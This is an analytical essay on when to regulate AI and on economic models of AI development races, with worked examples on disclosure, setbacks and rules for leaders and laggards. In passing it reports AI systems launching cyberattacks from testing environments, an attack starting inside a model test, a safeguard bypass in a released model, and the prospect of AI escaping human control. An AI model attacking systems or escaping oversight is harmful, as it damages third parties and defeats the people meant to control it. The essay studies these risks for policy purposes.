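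Private companies would adopt the technology sooner than the planner because they bear only part of the damage. In the model, regulators can address this by taxing each sector to reflect the damage companies ignore, or by banning use in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. If regulators lack the detailed information that sector-by-sector taxes require, the ban can still be better than no regulation.

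This supports caution in deploying a dangerous technology, but it is weak evidence about how long to wait before regulating one that is decades away. In the model, the estimated risk falls because the technology exists and no disaster has struck, so thirty years without transformative AI would not be evidence that it is safe. The model also requires the technology to grow more slowly than the discount rate, which may not hold for AI that doubles the pace of scientific progress. It does not cover human extinction, since its largest damages are a few times a sector's output.

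### Learning by use

The economist Joshua Gans presents a model in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) in which people discover some harms only by using AI, and wider use makes discovery more likely. He disputes the assumption that society learns about a technology's harms just by letting time pass.

Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and, if it is harmful, also does damage of 3 in each. A planner who sees a 35% chance of harm expects one period of full use to be worth 1 − 0.35 × 3 = −0.05. But after that period, the planner knows whether AI is harmful. If harmful AI can then be withdrawn, the second period has a 65% chance of bringing another 1 and no chance of a loss, so its expected value is 0.65. Ignoring discounting, the two periods together are worth 0.60, so even a mildly pessimistic planner should go ahead.

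If the planner cannot withdraw AI, full use is worth −0.10 over the two periods. The planner then does best by using AI in a little under half of the economy at first, which limits the lasting damage while giving a fair chance of finding the harm. Gans contrasts this with "lab learning", in which researchers can discover harms without anyone adopting the technology. The table shows his results for first-period adoption, compared with a world in which nobody learns anything.

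| How people discover harm | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Faster | Slower for optimists, possibly faster for pessimists |
| In a laboratory | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

The two models fit different harms. Gans gives the example of AI in schools, which might demotivate students by making assessment harder but might also give them new, personal ways to learn. Laboratory tests can measure the immediate effects but not how teachers and students will adapt over several years. The same is true of social media algorithms and probably of job losses. For such harms, a long ban would postpone much of the learning that is supposed to justify it. But these harms may still be hard to reverse. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools may be unable to give up chatbots even if chatbots turn out to harm learning.

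Developers can test for some other harms before release. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with extraordinary hacking abilities. It withheld the model from the public and gave a private version to companies such as Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks, which used it to find and fix flaws in their software (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, *The Next Mythos Moments*, 2026). Testers can also measure, without waiting for an attack, whether a model helps someone design a pathogen. Gans thinks better laboratory testing is a promising policy goal because it may be the cheapest way to learn.

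But testing can itself cause harm. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began inside an OpenAI test, and Leicht's *Locked Down* reports that Anthropic's systems have launched cyberattacks from the UK AI Security Institute's testing environments. Gans's model leaves out this risk, because its laboratory can fail to find a harm but cannot cause one.

Learning by use helps least when a harm leaves no later chance to respond. In Gans's model, a planner who discovers that AI is harmful can at least stop adopting more of it, but a government that has lost control of an AI system may not be able to. Releasing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, is a milder case. Just Security points out that nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public. Even if users discovered a danger quickly, they might be unable to do anything about the copies.

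Learning by use has so far worked better than many worried people expected. In March 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo propose limits on the speed of AI development that adjust as evidence arrives. They judge that the letter now looks premature, because more powerful systems had not done significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. But they published the paper in June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face attack.

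### The argument over waiting for evidence

The best-known case for waiting dates from the 2024 debate over SB 1047, California's vetoed safety-testing bill. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, argued in Hyperdimensional's *The Timing of AI Regulation* that the bill was premature. If later models proved dangerous, legislators could write a law to fit the danger, and the evidence would probably prompt the federal government to act, which Ball thought a better regulator than California. If progress stalled, as in earlier "AI winters", the law would have been unnecessary.

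Ball argued that anyone who feared waiting had to believe three things:

- Models would leap from harmless to catastrophic.
- Nobody would control those models properly.
- Governments would remain indifferent for the 6 to 18 months in which this happened.

Ball found the leap fairly believable, but the other two much less so. Companies kept the leading models on their own servers and could monitor how people used them. Governments had taken control of much of daily life within weeks of the pandemic's start.

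Ball's critics, however, need only think all this likely enough to justify the cost of the bill. In the two-period example, a 2% chance that the technology arrives first is enough if the loss is large. The disagreement is about how much SB 1047 would have cost and how much harm it would have prevented.

Rinehart (2025), of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, makes a financial version of the argument in *The Value of Waiting*. A company with a "real option" may invest now or keep the right to invest later, and Rinehart thinks regulators should value their power to wait in the same way. He also argues that waiting would not leave AI unregulated, because the federal government already has more than 500 regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, along with powers over consumer protection and product recalls.

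This is a good argument against passing a heavy law just to keep up with the technology. But financial options can expire, and a regulator's option expires if irreversible harm occurs before the regulator acts. Rinehart also says that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival. That seems to favour some rules now, since a government cannot detect much if developers don't have to report what they find.

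Anton Leicht, now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, worries more about rules going out of date. In *A Moving Target*, published in July 2025, Leicht argued that nobody yet knew enough to regulate advanced AI comprehensively. For example, the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models relied partly on the amount of computation used to train a model, but developers soon began getting better results by letting models compute for longer when answering. SB 1047 also used training thresholds, and Leicht thinks that within a year they would no longer have reliably identified the most advanced models.

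Winter and Bullock give the older example of the Audio Home Recording Act, which the United States passed in 1992 to deal with home taping. The personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost immediately.

The case for acting early is weaker if the rule is badly aimed. Suppose a rule passed today would prevent only a quarter of the loss if AI arrived soon, and legislators would have to pay for a new one if AI came later and proved dangerous. With a 10% chance of danger and q at 0.2, the loss would have to exceed 200 times the cost of the rule to justify passing it today, up from 46 times.

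Some rules are less likely than others to become outdated as AI changes. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers rather than particular models or their uses, so that the law does not have to define which models are dangerous. Leicht thinks whistleblower protection and reporting duties make sense whatever form AI takes, though he doubts that they are enough. He also admits that waiting is risky, because a new technique can raise capabilities suddenly and governments may recognise what they should have regulated only when it is too late. If he is right, governments that wait would avoid some outdated rules but might not learn in time what to write instead.

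In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), published in Lawfare, the law professor Matthew Tokson rejected the idea that governments should wait until they can measure the risk precisely. He was replying to the argument that the state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, made in *AI Snake Oil*, a newsletter that Arvind Narayanan co-wrote. Tokson responded that governments already act on rough estimates of the risks from pandemics and climate change. He cited a survey in which most AI experts gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a comparably bad outcome.

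Tokson recommends a "maximin" strategy when a technology poses a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. In the two-period example, the worst outcome of acting is paying c and the worst outcome of waiting is losing D, so maximin favours acting whenever D exceeds 1, far below the thresholds of 46 and 451. Once the risk counts as nontrivial, maximin ignores how likely the loss is, so it would justify almost any rule that costs less than the catastrophe.

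It also gives no clear answer when regulation could itself lead to a catastrophe. Winter and Bullock point out that powerful AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war, and that restrictions in democracies might leave authoritarian states to do the research. Tokson is right that a government need not wait for a precise probability, but it still has to roughly judge the odds, especially before it adopts a heavy rule.

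### What 2026 added

Mythos tested Ball's prediction that governments would react in time, and the US government did react quickly. On 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced the model, President Trump signed an order for voluntary testing of advanced models, which expressly stated that it created no licensing requirement. Ten days later the Commerce Department restricted exports of Mythos and its public version, Fable, after officials learned of a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could not check which users were American, so it withdrew both models everywhere. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to Rinehart's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (2026).

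So the government did act, but without the carefully fitted law that waiting was supposed to produce. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, which criticised the White House's earlier informal limits on Mythos, noted that officials had no specific authority to block a model and no set threshold for doing so. A year after praising the value of waiting, Rinehart complained that companies' freedom to release models depended on secret standards and executive discretion. He still seems to oppose hasty regulation, but his example shows that delaying a statute can lead to hasty regulation by other means.

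Ball's position has shifted further. In February 2026, in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, he still opposed detailed safety standards because he doubted that officials could write good ones, but he supported transparency laws and wanted independent bodies to check whether companies kept their promises. By May, in Hyperdimensional's *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*, he argued that catastrophic risks are often handled badly by markets and lawsuits and often need deliberate regulation, though he still feared overreaction more than inaction.

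After the export restrictions, Ball's *Leviathan Waking*, published in Hyperdimensional, called for Congress to pass a law binding both the industry and the government. Ball has an interest in the outcome because he is to build a policy team at OpenAI, as he announced on The Cognitive Revolution (*Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*).

Leicht also became more worried about delay. In July 2026, he and Alasdair Phillips-Robins argued that future dangers would be harder than Mythos to handle at short notice. Software companies can fix a flaw in weeks, but vaccines, protective equipment and systems for detecting pathogens take much longer to prepare. Exports of advanced chips and releases of open models are hard to reverse. They still favor restraint in much of AI policy, including on the economic effects of AI's spread, but they want the government to hire experts and prepare tests now, before Congress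 passes a major law.

They also see a weakness in waiting for evidence, since developers may withhold it. The government learned about Mythos because Anthropic told it. After seeing what followed, a company that found dangerous biological abilities in its next model might hesitate to report them unless the law required it to. A reporting duty would make waiting more valuable because legislators would learn more in the meantime.

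Winter and Bullock base their whole strategy on this idea. They would avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost without limit on expertise, access to information and flexible legal powers, because institutions take years to build. If transformative AI never comes, the loss is mostly public money. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, take a similar position on the automation of AI research. They want measures that cost little or bring clear benefits even if the danger proves unlikely, and that target only work that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.

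Capacity does not guarantee that a legislature will act on what it learns. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, but 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* explains that a strong AI bill would need 60 votes in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Growing industry influence could make later action even harder.

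In the two-period example, legislators always pass the rule once they know the technology is dangerous. If there is instead a 20% chance that they fail to, the loss needed to justify acting now falls from 451 to about 43 when q is 0.02. A legislature that has the votes today should count the risk of losing them as a reason not to wait.

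## Why the least cautious developer does not always win the race

How much a government loses by delaying a rule depends partly on how careful AI developers would be without it. Many people expect competition to keep developers from being very careful. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a standard version of this argument, in which a company that cuts its safety testing can release models sooner and gain on its rivals, who then cut their own testing to keep up. In a development race like this, several developers seek the same technology, and the first to get it gains much more than the rest. People often conclude that the least cautious developer will finish first and determine how dangerous the result is for everyone.

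The conclusion that the least cautious developer wins the race depends on two assumptions. The first is that developers are about equally able, since a more capable one could take precautions and still win. The second is that skipping precautions saves a useful amount of time or money.

Sources disagree about whether developers gain an advantage by spending less on safety. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that investors may prefer companies that spend on computing power instead of safety, and that cautious companies may turn down lucrative contracts. But Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that the pressure to release new models has also given companies strong reasons to build better alignment tools, which help make AI do what its makers intend. Customers may also favor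 companies that act on principle. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that Anthropic rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after it stood up to the Pentagon.

Both sides could be right about different precautions. Customers notice when a model ignores their instructions, so companies have a commercial reason to fix that. Few people choose a chatbot because its maker spent months checking whether it could help design a pathogen, so skipping that work is more likely to help a developer get ahead.

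### The Armstrong model

Much of the later work on AI races starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losers took.

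A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, teams don't care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much ability matters compared with skipping precautions. Skipping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, which makes up for the largest possible gap in ability when μ is 1, but only a quarter of the largest gap when μ is 4.

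Start with the case in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous, which costs ε/n. The teams stop cutting precautions when the gain equals the cost:

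se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en).

If μ is larger than en, they take every precaution.

Now suppose that each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. It wins if all the others are less capable, which has probability (x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹. Cutting safety by ε therefore costs ε(x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹. The gain is

εse × (n − 1)xⁿ⁻² / [(1 − s′)μⁿ⁻¹],

where s′ is how fast safety rises with capability. The 1 − s′ is there because more capable teams also take more precautions, which squeezes the scores closer together and makes a rival easier to overtake. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

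s = x / [e(n − 1) + 1],

up to a maximum of 1.

With private information, the most capable team takes the most precautions and still wins. When e = 1 and μ = 1, each of two teams sets its safety at half its capability. If their capabilities are 0.8 and 0.4, their safety levels are 0.4 and 0.2, and their scores are the same as their safety levels. The more careful team wins, but its AI has a 60% chance of causing a disaster.

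When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team again wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the runner-up. If the lead is Δ, the winner's safety is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. At e = 1, the runner-up takes no precautions, and the leader takes as many as it can without losing.

The table shows the average chance of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of ability (μ) | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows |
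|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

In each of these cases, the winner takes at least as many precautions as any loser. But the competition still makes the winner dangerous, because to win it has to be less careful than it would be without rivals.

All the teams in the model want the same things, so they differ in caution only because they differ in ability. A developer might instead be careless by temperament. Suppose one of two teams always takes every precaution and the other takes none, with random capabilities as before. The careful team wins only if its capability exceeds the other's by more than 1. That never happens when μ is 1, but it happens 28% of the time when μ is 4, so the careless team is then favored but far from certain to win.

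The industry in 2026 looks somewhat like the model. In July, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the Future of Life Institute had given Anthropic a C+ for safety, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades. Leading developers received the best grades, but even those were poor, and reviewers said that all three, along with Meta, had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. The grades don't measure how much competition contributed to these changes.

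### Whether disclosure makes a race more dangerous

In the model, more disclosure can make developers less cautious, which Armstrong and colleagues call an information hazard. At e = 1, the teams are safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that learns it has a close rival cuts its precautions, whereas a team that knows only that its own capability is high expects to win comfortably and has less reason to cut them.

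The result depends on enmity, as the third row of the table shows, and on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* criticises the similar assumption that whoever puts more into capabilities is sure to win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the Armstrong model. With two teams, the team that leads by g in score wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−mg)), where m is how decisive a small lead is. A team with a lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time if m is 1 and 98% of the time if m is 20. When m is low, cutting corners does little to improve a team's chance of winning, so teams do less of it.

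Luck can change whether private or public information is safer. In a simulation with enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information was safer until m reached about 6. They explain that when information is public, teams can see wide gaps as well as narrow ones, and they compete less when the gap is wide. They cite the Soviet Union's exaggeration of its missile programme in the 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviets were far ahead, and the United States rushed to build its own missiles. By 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4.

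Secrecy also makes it harder for rivals to slow down together. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can each speed up or pause at any time. A company that can hide new capabilities until it deploys them can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes breaking an informal truce more tempting.

On balance this seems to favour disclosure, except perhaps near the end of a close race between hostile rivals. A government can reduce the danger in that case by having companies report to a regulator in confidence, so that the regulator learns how close the race is without telling the competitors.

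### When a loser can cause the disaster

In the Armstrong model, the risk depends only on the winner's precautions. That assumption suits the danger from the first AI powerful enough to escape human control, but not from engineered pathogens, because a company in fifth place could release a model that helps someone make a pathogen.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) assumes that any developer can set off the catastrophe. Each developer decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but beyond some unknown threshold they destroy everyone, so the total risk depends only on the developer with the loosest restrictions. A developer with tighter restrictions than its rivals weakens its technology without making anyone safer. In equilibrium, therefore, all developers choose the same restrictions, and the one that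 most wants to win determines how tight those can be. The least cautious developer thus determines the risk whether or not it wins the race.

The danger can be high even if nobody cares much about winning. In Polborn's numerical example, the keener of two developers values victory at a tenth of what it would lose in a catastrophe. If a developer with a 10% stronger product wins 57% of the time, the safest equilibrium has a 7% chance of catastrophe. If the same advantage wins 95% of the time, the chance is 42%. Everyone being completely reckless is also always an equilibrium, because a developer achieves nothing by being careful when the others are not.

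Some companies' policies follow this reasoning. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes safety frameworks that let a company weaken its safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. The company reasons that doing so would then add little to the risk. That may be true of each decision alone, but if every company adopts the policy, the weakest safeguards in the industry become the standard.

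The models disagree about whether fewer developers would be safer. Adding teams makes disaster more likely in most versions of the Armstrong model. In Polborn's model, two is usually the most dangerous number of developers, because with more rivals a little extra recklessness is less likely to win the race. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that splitting the same resources among more companies shifts spending from safety to speed. Any one of these results would be a weak reason for a government to encourage mergers.

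### Setbacks and catastrophes

Carelessness may also set a developer back before the race is over. A setback is a failure that harms only the developer that caused it, unlike a catastrophe, which harms everyone. *To regulate or not* (2019) models an AI race in which an unsafe developer may suffer a setback and lose everything it has gained.

An example with invented numbers shows how setbacks add up. Two equally able teams must each complete W steps, and each step takes a random amount of time. The careful team never fails. The careless team works 1.2 times as fast on average, so it is the next to finish a step with probability 1.2/2.2, or about 55%. In one version, its carelessness has no other effect. In another, each of its steps carries a 1% chance of a setback that removes it from the race. In the version shown in the last column, that 1% chance is of a catastrophe instead.

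| Steps to finish (W) | Careless team wins, no setbacks | Careless team wins, with setbacks | Chance of catastrophe if its failures harm everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 54% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 66% | 59% | 9% |
| 100 | 90% | 33% | 63% |

Without setbacks, a longer race favours the careless team, because it is faster and luck evens out over time. But if setbacks can happen, that team has only a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without one, so it usually loses a race of that length despite its speed. In a ten-step race, its speed is still worth the risk.

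A long race can eliminate careless developers, but society benefits from this only if their failures merely set them back. If a failure harms everyone, a long race probably ends in catastrophe, and the careful team's restraint does nothing to prevent it.

Developers often stay in the race after real setbacks. *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent* cites Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015, and Boeing, whose 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Both are still among the largest companies in their industries. OpenAI kept releasing models after the Hugging Face attack. That attack was not purely a setback for OpenAI, because it harmed another company.

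Regulators can make carelessness riskier for a developer by suspending it or taking it to court before it causes greater harm. In the illustration, a 0.6% chance per step of being removed from the race would be enough to reduce the careless team's odds of winning a 100-step race to even. In a ten-step race, the chance per step would have to be about 2.7%. A fine that the company can easily pay would have much less effect.

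Fear of a catastrophe deters developers less reliably than fear of a setback. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that when a disaster would harm all racers alike, that harm does not affect whether each one chooses to race. If a rival is going to launch an equally dangerous system anyway, holding back only forfeits the benefit of winning. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a more hopeful conclusion about states. In their model, pausing lowers the risk, and it serves a state's own interest if the state thinks losing control would be bad enough compared with the benefit of winning. A developer's willingness to hold back therefore depends largely on whether it believes that doing so would make the world safer.

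### Whether AI is a race at all

All these models assume there is something to win. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, doubts this in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. Nobody won the race for electricity or cars in a way that mattered to the balance of power, and every developed country now has both. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either has them or doesn't. Alexander thinks AI is usually more like the stealth bomber, in that a country two years behind just has somewhat worse aircraft.

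The exception is an AI that improves itself so quickly that a six-month lead becomes overwhelming almost overnight. Writing before GPT-5 existed, Alexander was sceptical of this because computing power was often the limit. Alexander also argues that winning such a race would be very dangerous, since nobody would have time to correct the AI between one level of ability and the next. People who say that AI is an ordinary technology, but that safety would make their country lose the race, therefore hold incompatible views.

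In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Lawfare, 2026), Arbel and Tokson make a similar case about the United States and China. They argue that military competition in AI has no finish line and that knowledge leaks too quickly for a lead to last. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and said little about how it worked. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later. Seeing that the approach worked was enough for competitors to redirect their efforts. Arbel and Tokson concede that some technological leads have lasted for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the machines that make advanced chips, but they attribute this to factories and manufacturing know-how that are hard to copy.

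They also doubt that self-improving AI would give anyone a lasting lead. They argue that returns usually diminish, that hardware and electricity would become the bottlenecks, and that rivals would catch up once their own systems began improving themselves. This is the weakest part of their case. A rival that catches up in a year may be too late if the leader can do something irreversible in six months, and the forecasts of November 2026 make rapid self-improvement harder to dismiss.

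Belief in a prize can create a race even if the prize doesn't exist. Arbel and Tokson warn that each country may see the other's investment as a threat and respond by investing more. In the Armstrong model, developers also cut precautions according to how much they mind losing, whether or not they are right to mind. Still, doubts about the prize weaken the common argument that regulation would make a country lose the race. If AI develops gradually over decades, a rule that delays a country by a few months is unlikely to leave it permanently behind. If AI develops in a sudden leap, both the lead and the precautions matter more.

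### Rules for leaders and rules for laggards

Governments often regulate only the largest developers, as California's SB 53 does. In the Armstrong model, this can backfire when a rule is strict and a rival is close behind. The table applies the model's logic to four invented rules, again using the teams with capabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 and e = 1, and assuming that each team knows the other's capability.

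| Rule | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Winner | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0 | Leader | 60% |
| Leader must reach 0.6 | 0.6 | Just under 0.2 | Laggard | 80% |
| Laggard must reach 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | Leader | 40% |
| Both must reach 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Leader | 0% |

The rule for the leader alone lowers its score to 0.2, and the laggard wins by taking slightly fewer precautions than would produce a tie. A weaker rule for the laggard alone makes the eventual winner safer, because the leader can take more precautions without losing. When both must reach 0.6, the leader can take every precaution without losing. If luck played some part in the race, the effects would be less stark but would probably go in the same direction.

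Developers close behind the leader may be the most tempted to take risks, which is a good reason for rules to cover them too. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found this temptation among participants who fell behind. *Don't rely on a race to the top* makes the practical case for "lifting up the floor". Meta published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did, which shows that good examples can spread slowly when nothing obliges others to follow them.

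A national law may not reach every laggard. The three companies that failed the July grading are American, Chinese and European, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). A government that cannot bind foreign developers has to consider how large a lead its own companies have before it adopts heavy regulation, but it can start light regulation without waiting for an international agreement.

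Other dangers require rules that start with the leader. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the risk depends on how far the most capable AI has advanced beyond what safety research can handle, so a laggard adds no risk until it catches up. Both developers race when the risk is low, but if it is high enough, the leader may pause out of self-interest while the laggard keeps racing. A rule restricting the leader would reduce this kind of danger immediately, but it would also have to cover the laggard by the time the laggard caught up. With a longer timeline, the laggard is more likely to catch up before transformative AI arrives.

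## How the length of a race changes which rules help

In a longer race, developers have more income to earn or lose before anyone wins. If that income is large enough, a company has a reason to be careful even when no law requires it. *To regulate or not*, by The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco Santos and Tom Lenaerts, concludes from this that a government may need to enforce safety in a short race but encourage risk-taking in a long one.

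### The model

Two developers compete in a race of W steps. At each step they share an income of b from product sales, and the first to finish also wins a prize of B. If they tie, they split the prize. A developer that takes precautions pays a cost of c at each step and moves at speed 1. A developer that skips them pays nothing and moves at a higher speed, s, so it finishes in W/s steps and takes a larger share of the income until then.

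A developer that skips precautions runs two risks. The first is a setback, in which it loses all its earnings and the prize. The probability of a setback is p_r if the developer skips precautions at every step, and half that if it skips them half the time. The second risk is that customers find out the product is unsafe and refuse to use it. This happens with probability p_fo at each step, and the developer then loses that step's income. In the model, this detection serves as a simple form of regulation.

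Each developer follows one of three strategies. An "always safe" developer takes precautions at every step, and an "always unsafe" developer never does. A "conditionally safe" developer takes precautions at the first step and then copies what its rival did in the previous step.

A race is short if the prize per step, B/W, is much larger than b, and long if it is much smaller, whatever its length in years. Suppose AI companies expect to share $50 billion a year for 20 years, or $1 trillion in all. They are in a short race if the final prize is worth $10 trillion, and in a long race if it is worth $100 billion. So even someone who thinks transformative AI is decades away should expect developers to behave as they do in a short race, if they also think it would be worth almost any amount to its owner.

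Strategies spread by imitation in a population of 100 developers. Occasionally, one developer compares its average payoff with another's and may copy the other's strategy. The chance of copying is 50% if their payoffs are equal and approaches 100% as the other's lead grows. Developers also occasionally try a strategy at random. When only two strategies compete in a large population, imitation favours the one that earns more against an even mix of both. That strategy may not be the one that would make developers richest if they all adopted it, and the model's case for regulation comes from this mismatch.

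### Short races

In a short race, income and the cost of precautions are too small to matter, so only the prize counts. Two safe developers finish together after W steps and get B/2 each, or B/(2W) per step. Two unsafe developers also split the prize, but they finish s times as fast and keep their winnings with probability 1 − p_r, so each gets (1 − p_r)sB/(2W) per step. Developers as a group are better off being safe when 1 > (1 − p_r)s, which means

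p_r > 1 − 1/s.

To see what imitation favours, add up what each strategy earns against a safe rival and an unsafe one. A safe developer gets B/(2W) against another safe developer and nothing against an unsafe one, which always finishes first. An unsafe developer gets (1 − p_r)sB/W against a safe rival and half that against an unsafe one. Imitation therefore favours safety when 1 > 3s(1 − p_r), or

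p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. The next table shows the payoffs per step at a setback risk of 60%, which lies between these thresholds, for a prize of 10,000 and a race of 100 steps.

| Developer's strategy | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 50 | 0 |
| Always unsafe | 60 | 30 |

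Each developer earns more by being unsafe, whatever its rival does. But if both are unsafe, each gets 30, so a rule that makes both take precautions leaves them better off, with 50 each. The conditional strategy does not solve the problem, because a developer that starts copying its rival at the second step is already behind and never catches up.

A safety rule does not raise developers' payoffs when the setback risk is outside this range. Above 78%, developers take precautions anyway, and below 33%, they are better off without precautions. At a risk of 10%, for example, two unsafe developers earn 67.5 each per step, and a rule that made them take precautions would cut that by about a quarter.

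### Long races

In a long race the prize hardly matters and developers compete for income. Suppose income is 4 per step, safety costs 1, unsafe developers move at a speed of 1.5, and customers have a 50% chance of detecting each unsafe developer. Two safe developers earn 2 each and pay 1 for precautions, which leaves 1. If both developers are unsafe and customers detect only one, the other takes the whole market. The two therefore lose the step's income only when customers detect both, which happens a quarter of the time, so each earns 1.5 on average. Setbacks, which occur with probability p_r, reduce this to 1.5(1 − p_r). Safety is better for the group when that amount is less than 1, so p_r must again exceed 1/3.

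But imitation now favours safety at any level of risk. Against an unsafe rival, a safe developer has the whole market half the time and a smaller share otherwise, and earns 1.8 after paying for precautions. It earns 1 against a safe rival, for a total of 2.8. An unsafe developer earns 1.2 against a safe rival and 1.5 against an unsafe one, for a total of 2.7 even if setbacks never happen.

If the setback risk is 20%, two unsafe developers would each earn 1.2 per step, but imitation leads them to play safe and earn 1. This is why *To regulate or not* suggests that a government may need to promote risk-taking in a long race. Safety requirements would do harm here for the same reason. With no detection, developers facing a 20% risk would skip precautions and earn 1.6 each. Monitoring that caught half of unsafe steps would lead them to take precautions and cut their payoff by more than a third.

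The model's formulas also cover the cases in between. The next table keeps the same numbers, sets the prize at 10,000 and compares only the always-safe and always-unsafe strategies.

| Steps in the race (W) | Prize per step | Safety is better for developers as a group above | Imitation favours safety above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 33% risk | 77% risk |
| 1,000 | 10 | 33% | 69% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 33% | 33% |
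| 100,000 | 0.1 | 33% | 3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 33% | any risk |

With these numbers, the length of the race changes how much risk developers accept, but not how much they should accept as a group. They accept too much in a short race and too little in a long one.

A government could also get the effect of a longer race, without slowing anyone down, by shrinking the prize. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) mentions the Windfall Clause, a proposal for AI companies to share extraordinary profits widely, and asks when such schemes reduce competitive pressure. In this model, if the winner of a 1,000-step race had to give away 90% of the prize, developers would have the same incentives as in the 10,000-step row, so they would take precautions at any risk above 33% instead of 69%. The sharing would be hard to enforce because the winning company would have just become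 extremely powerful.

### Whether anyone notices

In this model, long races make developers careful only if customers or regulators are fairly likely to notice carelessness. If carelessness goes unnoticed, an unsafe developer takes most of the income at every step when its rival is safe, and imitation favours the always-safe strategy only if the risk of a setback is above 64%.

The conditional strategy does better without detection, but partly because of a questionable assumption. When it meets an unsafe rival in a long race, it copies that rival for nearly the whole race, so it should face nearly the same chance of a setback. The January 2020 version of *To regulate or not* calculates its payoff as if it faced none, so two developers that behave almost identically get different payoffs. The last column of this table corrects for that.

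| Chance of detection per step | Safety is better for the group above | Imitation favours always safe above | Favours conditionally safe above, as published in January 2020 | Favours conditionally safe above, if copying carries the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% risk | 64% | 25% | 50% |
| 25% | 47% | 40% | 23% | 47% |
| 50% | 33% | any risk | 17% | 33% |

The group's later papers describe the setback as depending on the winner's omissions. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, a human experiment based on the model, applies the setback only to players who win or tie. That would explain the missing risk, because the copier always finishes second. But this rule is hard to defend for a long race, because a company that skips safety testing for twenty years can have a serious accident whether or not it would have finished first.

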